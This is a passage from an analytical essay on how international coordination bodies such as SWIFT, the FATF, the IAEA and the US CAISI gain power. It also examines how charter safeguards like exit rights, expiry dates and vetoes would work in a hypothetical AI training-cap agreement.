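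A coordination body can gain power without mission creep if its members knowingly agree to the change. When governments extended the Montreal Protocol to more chemicals in 2016, each could read the new text and decide whether to ratify it. One member can also capture a body without the body gaining any new powers. If one country pays most of an inspectorate's budget and picks the sites it visits, the inspectors may never exceed their remit while still serving that country. Whether a new power counts as mission creep also depends on whose consent matters, because a few founders may knowingly grant a power that everyone else experiences as creep.

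### Five routes

A coordination body may find that it can't do its original job without control over a related area. The political scientist Ernst Haas called this spillover in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries had put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority in 1952. A common market in steel meant little while each government set its own freight rates, so pressure grew to coordinate those too, and in 1957 the six agreed on a common market in almost everything. Similarly, better algorithms weaken a limit on AI training, so the body enforcing it would soon want control over researchers too. But spillover can stop. France blocked further European integration for much of the 1960s, and by 1975 Haas was calling theories of this kind obsolescent.

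Staff can also expand a body's work through how they interpret its mandate. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international officials gain power from expertise, because they classify problems and define the solutions. The UN refugee agency began work in 1951 with a three-year mandate, mainly to help people displaced by events before that year. When some 200,000 Hungarians fled the Soviet invasion of 1956, the agency's lawyers argued that the exodus stemmed from the communist takeover of the late 1940s, so the refugees qualified. Governments accepted this, removed the date limit in 1967 and dropped the agency's time limit in 2003. Mission creep often begins this way, with officials doing something useful. AI evaluators will have at least as much room for interpretation when they decide what counts as a dangerous capability.

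In a crisis, a body may use a power before its members have granted it. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the World Health Organization advised travellers to avoid Toronto, although its members had never given it clear authority to issue such warnings. Two years later they wrote a version of the power into the International Health Regulations. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen's *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019) studies such cases, including one in which the power was later curbed. After the September 11 attacks, the UN Security Council greatly expanded a list of terrorist suspects whose assets governments had to freeze, without giving the suspects a hearing. One suspect won a case in the EU's highest court in 2008, and the next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. In Kreuder-Sonnen's account, emergency powers tend to last if their defenders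 persuade others that they are proportionate, and to shrink if critics win that argument.

Whoever controls the hub of a shared channel can use it as a weapon. A government with legal power over the hub can do this even if the hub's operators don't want it to. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes two ways. The government can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut somebody off from it (the chokepoint effect).

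Voluntary standards can become requirements for doing business. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), trace how private standard-setters such as the International Organization for Standardization gained influence through this process. Their standards are not binding in themselves, but since 1995, World Trade Organization rules have generally required governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A manufacturer that unsuccessfully opposed a standard in a technical committee may therefore be legally required to follow it in dozens of countries.

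### SWIFT

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but moves no money itself. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it in Belgium as a cooperative to replace slow and insecure telex messages. It now connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began to subpoena records from SWIFT's American data centre to trace terrorist money. Bank customers did not know this until newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. Governments later also used SWIFT to cut off banks. In March 2012, under pressure from the US Congress, the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected about 30. Most of them returned in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. When the United States withdrew from that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, SWIFT suspended several Iranian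 banks again, although the EU opposed the American sanctions and had forbidden European companies to comply with them. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks over the invasion of Ukraine.

It is hard to say how much damage the disconnections did. Iran's oil exports fell by about half after 2011, but a European oil embargo and tougher American sanctions began at nearly the same time.

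Governments that could punish SWIFT or its directors, not SWIFT itself, gained the power to decide who could use the banking system. SWIFT did not want that role, and its board still describes the service as neutral. It became an instrument of foreign policy with little change to its charter. The governments' power is limited, however, because each use of it gives other countries a reason to join alternative systems. Russia started its own message system in 2014 and China launched a payment system in 2015, partly to make themselves harder to cut off.

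An AI agreement would probably create hubs too. A server that issues chip licences, or a secure cluster that reruns rivals' training segments, would be subject to the laws of the country hosting it. That country's government could demand the hub's records, as the Treasury did, no matter how carefully the members had drafted the charter.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money. It began with 16 members and in 1990 published 40 recommendations, which no treaty makes binding. Its subject then widened:

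| Year | Addition |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Money from serious crimes other than drug trafficking |
| 2001 | Terrorist financing, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks |
| 2012 | Money for weapons of mass destruction |
| 2019 | Detailed rules for cryptocurrency businesses, and a mandate with no end date |

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions, most of them small, such as Nauru and the Cook Islands. It eventually named 23, and had removed all of them by 2006, after they changed their laws. It still runs a blacklist, which from October 2022 named North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and a longer grey list of countries under closer monitoring. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to its standards, but the FATF has only about 40 members. The other 160 or so have a voice through regional bodies but do not take the decisions.

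The FATF puts pressure on countries through banks rather than fines. A payment from a listed country means extra checks for a bank and a risk of trouble with its own regulator. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing cut a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. That is a very large effect for a list that formally only increases scrutiny. The exact figure is uncertain, because listed countries often have other problems that drive investors away.

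The FATF gained power mainly as its voluntary standards hardened, a process that a crisis in 2001 pushed along. Its members knowingly agreed to each step, since their ministers approved the mandate. For Nauru, the FATF decided the rules, market pressure made them compulsory, there was no membership to give up, and a group that excluded Nauru could extend the list of subjects. From Nauru's position, the FATF meets all four tests. A club of frontier AI countries could follow the same path by publishing safety standards, listing the governments that fell short, and letting chip sellers and cloud companies decide how to respond. The club would be effective against outsiders, where most arrangements that rely on consent are weak, but the same market pressure would make it hard for outsiders to escape.

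### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, a site they had visited regularly. They had been checking the nuclear material that Iraq declared, as their agreement with Iraq provided.

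The agency's powers then grew in two ways. First, its 35-state Board of Governors decided that the agency already had the authority to take some stronger measures, such as collecting environmental samples at places inspectors could already enter. In February 1992 the Board also reaffirmed that the agency could ask for a special inspection of undeclared sites. Second, the agency sought new consent from states for measures beyond its existing authority. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires states to declare much more and gives inspectors wider access at short notice. More than 140 states have each chosen to bring one into force.

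States could still refuse. North Korea turned down a special inspection in February 1993 and announced a few weeks later that it would leave the treaty. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from the end of 2003, stopped in early 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. States therefore knowingly granted most of the authority the agency gained after 1991. Only the Board's reading of its existing rights resembles mission creep, and those rights covered states that had already agreed to inspections. But because the agency depended on consent, it was weakest in the countries that worried other states most.

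### From voluntary tests to release reviews

The US body that tests frontier models is an ongoing case. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in late 2023, and the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Officials were not blocking releases, but Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to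 share AI models with US government* (2026) noted that the reviews could influence how and when models reached the public.

Some people in Washington already expected this to become compulsory. Later that month President Trump called off the signing of an order on model reviews about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary system could become a licensing system. On 2 June Trump signed a milder version, which cut the review window from 90 days to a maximum of 30. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government access before they release it to other trusted partners. The director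 of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. The order rules out any mandatory licence and does not mention CAISI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless saw "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary form.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew them from public use. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) traces the decision to a report from Amazon about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and quotes a source who thought an agreed scale for rating such weaknesses might have made the controls unnecessary. OpenAI then held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, after talks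 with officials, OpenAI announced a general release, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank firmly opposes the president, but it grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its description matches what Sacks, on the opposite political side, had feared. Altman called the process productive, but he has reason to be polite because his company needs the government's goodwill for its next model.

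The rules remained secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only potential participants would see them, after Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms had met officials to review a draft. The administration finished the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a left-right coalition that wanted the text released. Capture by the companies under review is therefore a risk, as is overreach by the state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to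 catch mistakes.

The closest fit is the route in which a voluntary standard hardens, sped up here by alarm over what Mythos could do. But the new influence over releases went to the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Department's export officials, not to CAISI. CAISI's budget was $15 million, against the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thought it needed for the work the administration had assigned it, and one critic quoted by Axios called it "sidelined". As with SWIFT, watching the body's charter for signs of mission creep would not have revealed the shift.

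Four pieces of evidence would settle how far the process has gone:

- the text of the framework, including what follows if a developer declines
- a case in which a developer refused a request to delay and released its model anyway, with or without punishment
- a record of whether test results, or something else, decided the June and July cases
- a sign that officials will give up the practice once the alarm over cyberattacks fades

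The lack of a refusal proves little on its own, since companies would also comply if they agreed with the requests.

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that killing the draft order would not keep the government out, and that officials would instead get access through back channels, on terms they set case by case. The export controls partly support this, because they came through a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. Limiting a coordinating body's formal powers may just move the decisions to places with fewer rules.

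### What Congress might add

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would write CAISI into law. Most of the duties in the June draft concern voluntary guidelines, testing methods, and studies of American and foreign systems. The law firm Haug Partners reads the draft as also giving CAISI rulemaking authority and oversight of compulsory audits, which would be a much larger change than the list of duties suggests.

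OpenAI published a blueprint on the day Trump signed the order. The blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release, but CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a test binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to keep pace with them. CAISI would also develop its methods together with the firms it evaluates. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved.

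Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act goes further. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license private verifiers, and the largest developers would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for a limited period, subject to court review, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so the office could not use them to widen the law's coverage. It could, however, expand the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, which it would also write.

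*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds the same structure in all three serious bills that existed in early December. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the administration already does.

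If one of these bills passes, it may concentrate power, but this would not be mission creep in the strict sense because Congress would have granted the power openly. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so other centres of oversight would remain, but no state could reverse a federal decision to block a model.

### How often bodies grow

Theories of mission creep are based on bodies that grew, so we can't use them to judge how common growth is. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tried to count the organisations that failed. Of some 560 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, more than a third no longer existed.

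Many of the survivors do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray found that only about 52 percent of the international economic organisations she examined were functioning. About 10 percent were effectively dead, and the other 38 percent were "zombies", which kept meeting without making progress on their mandates. Gray found that vitality depended a good deal on whether the secretariat had autonomy and could attract capable staff. Barnett and Finnemore expect officials to expand their work under the same conditions, so the features that keep a body useful may also make it more likely to expand beyond its mandate.

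Export coordination during the Cold War, a close precedent for chip controls, also became less centralized. From 1949 the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and any of its eventual 17 members could veto another's export. The members closed it in 1994, after the Cold War ended. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each government decide which exports to allow.

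Judging by these figures, a new AI body is more likely to become dormant than to become a central authority. But the average may be a poor guide, because most of the organisations in these studies dealt with matters that great powers could safely neglect, while a body that controlled access to frontier AI would control something every government wants. A dormant body would not help slow a race, and it could do harm if governments kept relying on its checks after they had become a formality.

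### Strong enough to enforce, strong enough to rule

People who distrust any agreement with real penalties often argue that a body strong enough to stop the United States or China from cheating would be strong enough to rule them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2.3 points was enough to deter a developer that would probably be caught. A body that could impose that penalty at will could also use the threat to make the developer give up anything it valued at less than 2.3 points, such as customers' data or a seat on its board.

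But the argument holds only if the same body makes the demand, decides whether the developer has complied and carries out the threat. In nuclear inspection, the IAEA's staff collect the evidence, the 35 states on its Board judge whether a country has broken its obligations, and only the Security Council can order sanctions. An inspector who wanted to extort a government would have nothing to threaten it with. The claim therefore fails for the IAEA, which has helped bring severe penalties on Iran but has no power to govern any country.

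Separating judgment from punishment works only if each party can refuse to act. The FATF lists countries and banks penalise them, but a bank can't safely ignore a listing it thinks is unfair. SWIFT likewise had no real choice but to obey the EU. In both cases the judge could count on the punisher to comply, so the formal separation did little to protect the target.

Dividing an agency's powers among separate bodies can stop it from ruling, but cannot take away a strong member state's existing power to act alone. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

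Delay is the most serious drawback. An Iranian exile group exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure. A developer could finish a forbidden training run in far less time.

The AI arrangements differ a good deal in who would do each job:

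| Arrangement | Who detects | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection, on the New START model | Each state | Each state | Each state, by racing again |
| Shared auditor for several companies | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its contracts |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A technical body and national intelligence services | The Executive Council | The governments on that council |
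| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, then the courts | The Commerce Secretary |
| Certification for chip imports | National regulators and an agency | The agency | Exporting countries |

Mutual inspection gives the same parties all three jobs without creating a central authority, because neither state gains new power over its rival. But with no neutral judge, a false accusation can end the agreement. The shared auditor comes closest to the central authority that critics fear.

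The FRONTIER Act separates judging from punishing less than it seems to. The Secretary who acts on the verifiers' findings would also appoint the Under Secretary who licenses them, and the summary doesn't require a verifier's referral before the Secretary can issue an order. That leaves the courts as the main independent check. Whether Belfield's import scheme separates the two depends on whether exporters could refuse to enforce a decision they thought wrong. If every sale legally required a certificate, the agency's decision to withhold one would itself be the punishment. Chip signatures also combine judging and punishing, since a key-holder does both by refusing to sign, but they divide that power among several key-holders.

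Members could recover much of the lost time by agreeing on penalties in advance, so that a finding triggers them without another round of talks. This gives the judge more power, though only slightly more if the judge just applies a numerical limit on compute. A judge who could decide, with immediate effect, whether a model is too dangerous to release would have considerable power over every developer.

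## Rules meant to keep a coordination body limited

Governments that set up a coordination body can limit its power through its charter. They can list its powers and make the list hard to change, let members leave, set an expiry date, let members veto decisions, or split the work among separate institutions. Governments have tried all five elsewhere. Each limits the body but can also help a defector.

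### A closed list of powers

The European Union has the best-developed rule against a body expanding its own mandate. Under the principle of conferral, in Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the Union may act only within the powers its member states have given it, and all other powers remain with the states. The treaty also makes the Union's powers hard to expand, because every member state must ratify an amendment and the simplified amendment procedure cannot be used to increase them.

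Conferral limits the European Union to some extent, but the Union's own court decides what the list of conferred powers covers. Denmark asked the court to strike down a 2022 directive on minimum wages, arguing that the treaties leave pay to the member states. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025) reports that the judges annulled two provisions and upheld the rest. They ruled that the treaties forbid only direct interference in pay, not every measure that affects it.

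National parliaments can also object to a proposed law under the principle of subsidiarity, under which the Union should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* describes this early-warning procedure. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes and eight weeks to object. If the objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter in matters of justice and security, the Commission must review its proposal, but it can keep the proposal if it gives reasons. Parliaments have triggered this "yellow card" three times, and Kreilinger (2016) gives the votes for the first two.

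| Year | Proposal | Objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike | 12 parliaments, 19 votes | The Commission withdrew it for lack of political support, but denied a breach |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 14 parliaments, 18 votes | The Commission kept it |
| 2016 | Rules on workers posted abroad | 14 chambers in 11 countries | The Commission kept it |

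National parliaments have never triggered the stronger "orange card", which needs a majority of their votes. The yearly counts in the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) add up to 528 formal objections since 2010. In 2024 there were 14, six of them from Sweden, and no proposal drew more than three. States have had more success by staying out, as several did with the prosecutor's office, which began work in 2021 without them.

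According to Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, the Commission opposes a lower threshold. Requiring treaty change makes it hard to give the Union more power, but it also makes it hard to strengthen the checks on the Union.

A closed list of powers also makes it easier to cheat in secret. If an AI inspectorate may visit only large data centres, developers can spread their training across small ones to avoid inspection. Closing the gap would require an amendment, and a member already using the gap could refuse to ratify it.

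### The right to leave

A coordination body has to be careful what it demands of members that can withdraw. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, notes that each party judges this for itself and that the treaty has no procedure for testing its good faith. North Korea's inspection agreement applied only while it was a party to the treaty, so withdrawing would also end the inspections.

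The notice period helped once, when North Korea gave notice in March 1993, soon after refusing the special inspection. Talks with the United States followed, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994, after former US President Jimmy Carter visited North Korea's leader, the two countries agreed a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium programme for nearly a decade.

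On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after all, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the general view is that the withdrawal took effect three months later, on 10 April. The UN Security Council had those three months to respond, but China and Russia blocked even a statement, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has now assembled about 60 warheads.

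Bunn and Rhinelander argue in *NPT Withdrawal* that states have only a limited right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They say its drafters required notice to the Security Council so that the Council could respond, including by delaying or forbidding a withdrawal that threatened peace. They also describe two proposals from 2004. Germany wanted to bar a state from leaving while it was breaking the treaty, and France wanted states that left to return nuclear equipment they had acquired as members. Kirgis agrees that the Council could impose penalties but notes that any permanent member could veto them.

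Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iranian legislators were discussing withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stricter exit rules would make it harder to join an agreement, learn from it and then leave. They would also bring the body closer to meeting the third test of a central authority, that its members cannot easily leave.

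### Expiry dates

An expiry date is meant to end a power unless its supporters can justify it again. After the September 11 attacks, the US Congress widened the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and set several of them to expire at the end of 2005. One let wiretaps follow a suspect from phone to phone. Another, Section 215, let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an intelligence investigation. In 2004, Congress added a third temporary power, for surveillance of suspected terrorists with no known foreign backer.

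*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions, which moved the expiration date to February 2006, December 2009, February 2010, February 2011, May 2011, June 2015, December 2019 and March 2020. Five of the eight lasted a year or less, which suggests that legislators often postponed the debate.

The deadline mattered more once the public knew how the government was using the powers, because it gave critics a chance to limit them. In 2013, news organisations used leaked documents to reveal that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215. The controversy made renewal harder, and the powers lapsed for a day in June 2015 before Congress renewed them with new limits. They expired in March 2020, more than 14 years after the original deadline, and Congress had not revived them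 a year later. The government could still use them in investigations that had begun before they expired.

A known end date also weakens an agreement between rivals. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish racing in the last round, so both sides race then. Because they will do so whatever happens earlier, the threat of racing in the last round cannot deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Members can avoid this problem if they expect the agreement to be renewed, but the more confident they are of renewal, the less the expiry date limits the body.

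### Vetoes

At the UN Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. They have cast about 300 vetoes since 1946. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast nearly half of them and the United States more than a quarter, while Britain and France last used their vetoes in 1989.

Vetoes kept the UN Security Council from becoming an instrument of one Cold War bloc, but they also limited what it could do. It passed about 650 resolutions in its first 44 years and has passed more than 2,000 since. Before 1990 it imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia and South Africa.

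The number of vetoes cast understates the veto's effect, because the threat of one is often enough to weaken a resolution. In 1993, most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No member cast a veto, but because China objected, the resolution only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, which it refused to do.

A member that breaks the rules can use a veto to block action against itself. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. An AI agreement could also require members to abstain from votes on penalties against themselves, though the strongest members might then refuse to sign.

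### Separate detection, judgement and punishment

Dividing these jobs in nuclear inspection did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. The IAEA's inspectors reported their suspicions and its Board referred the case to the UN Security Council, which issued no binding order. The separation protected North Korea from an overreaching inspectorate, but it also meant the inspectors could not issue an order when the Council did not.

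The World Trade Organization has no penalties of its own and leaves enforcement to the governments in a dispute. A government that thinks another has broken the rules brings evidence to an independent panel. If the complaining government wins and the other does not comply, it can raise its own tariffs on that country's goods, up to a value that arbitrators set.

Enforcing World Trade Organization (WTO) rules through retaliation can be very slow. The United States complained about European subsidies for Airbus in October 2004 and received permission to retaliate, against $7.5 billion of goods a year, in October 2019. Retaliation also favours large economies. In 2000, Ecuador won the right to retaliate against the EU over bananas, but never used it because higher tariffs would have hurt its own economy. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases because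 the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing it.

### Ten parties and a training cap

Suppose ten governments, which between them host every frontier developer, agree to cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A decisive result takes 10²⁷ operations when they sign, and better algorithms halve that number every eight months. Their charter has all five safeguards:

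- Inspectors may enter declared data centres, but need a panel's approval to go anywhere else. Any new power needs ratification by all ten members.
- A member may leave on 90 days' notice.
- The agreement lapses after two years unless eight members renew it.
- A joint penalty needs eight of the ten votes, so any three members can veto it (an example of k-of-n approval).
- Inspectors report, the panel judges, and the members respond.

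The expiry date helps because the cap goes out of date. After about 27 months, a run under the 10²⁶-operation cap would be enough for the decisive result. A renewal at two years gives the members an occasion to lower the cap before then.

Now suppose that, shortly before the renewal, one member secretly starts the decisive run on 100,000 undeclared chips. At the speed used in the earlier examples, the run would have taken 289 days when the agreement began. It now takes 36. The others' response might go like this:

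| Step | Finished by |
|---|---|
| Inspectors notice unexplained power use | Day 10 |
| The panel approves a visit to the undeclared site | Day 15 |
| Inspectors visit and report | Day 22 |
| The panel hears the accused member and finds a breach | Day 36 |
| The members vote on a penalty | Day 43 |

The day counts are assumptions, and they are short compared with those in nuclear inspections or trade disputes. Even so, the penalty comes a week after the run ends. When the agreement began, the same 43 days would have been only 15 percent of the length of a run.

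The separation of functions fails first, because members who have the inspectors' report on day 22 would be unlikely to wait two weeks for the panel. If they act on the report alone, the inspectors in effect become the judges, and a mistaken report could bring penalties on an innocent member. The veto is the next problem, since the cheating member needs only two allies to block a joint penalty.

### A member that leaves

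A member could instead openly give notice and legally train a model up to the cap before it leaves. After two years, a decisive result takes 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, so the departing member would have only a fifth of the work left, which 100,000 chips can finish in about a week. The 90-day notice period would therefore be most of the time the other nine members have to respond. If the member left in one day, as North Korea did, they would have almost no time.

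The right to leave is the first rule to fail in this case. The nine would want to keep inspectors in the leaver's data centres, or make it give up chips it had bought as a member, much as France and Germany proposed for nuclear equipment. Either condition would give the body power over a government that no longer consented to it. If the nine respected the exit, their main choices would be to race, which would end the agreement, or to threaten the leaver from outside the agreement.

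The nine could agree beforehand on what each will do when someone gives notice. They could also set the cap far below the decisive amount, so that a member that leaves starts with less of the work done. With a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the same member would need 33 days after its notice ran out to reach the decisive amount.

### Members that ask for more power

In the third case, nobody defects, but a model trained legally under the cap turns out to be able to break into power-grid control systems. Frightened members ask the inspectorate to enter any site and halt any training run. If each of the ten members had a 90 percent chance of ratifying this expansion of its powers in time, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35 percent.

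The closed list of powers is the first of these rules to fail. Members who needed to act quickly would probably interpret the existing powers broadly, as the World Health Organization did when it issued travel warnings during the SARS epidemic. If they voted for a temporary power instead, they would probably keep extending it, as Congress did with temporary provisions of the PATRIOT Act.

Making a coordination body's powers harder to renew each time would partly limit it. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and every later one needs 60 percent. A body with ten parties could likewise require eight votes for the first renewal, nine for the second and all ten for the third.

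Suppose each member has a 95 percent chance of voting to renew while the emergency is real, and an 80 percent chance, out of habit or caution, after it has passed. If the votes are independent, these are the chances that the power survives three renewals:

| Votes needed | Emergency still real | Emergency over |
|---|---|---|
| Eight each time | 97% | 31% |
| Eight, then nine, then ten | 54% | 3% |

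The rising threshold is much better at ending a power that nobody needs, but it would also end a necessary one almost half the time. Real votes are not independent, so members who all follow the same ally could renew the power every time.

Speed and limits conflict because each safeguard gives somebody a chance to refuse, and people need time to use it. Better algorithms shorten training runs, but hearings still take as long. Members can ease the conflict by limiting quick decisions to small, reversible ones. For example, any three members could order a 14-day freeze on a suspected cluster as soon as inspectors reported, and only the panel could extend it. In the secret-cheat example, the freeze would begin on day 22, with about 60 percent of the run complete, and give the panel the two weeks it needs. A mistaken freeze would delay an innocent member by two weeks, so the charter would also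 have to limit how often the same three members could order one.

Someone still has to carry out a freeze order. If the cheating government's chips have no locks, the body can only ask that government to comply, even though it is already breaking its word. The other nine members can only make the threats they could have made without the body.
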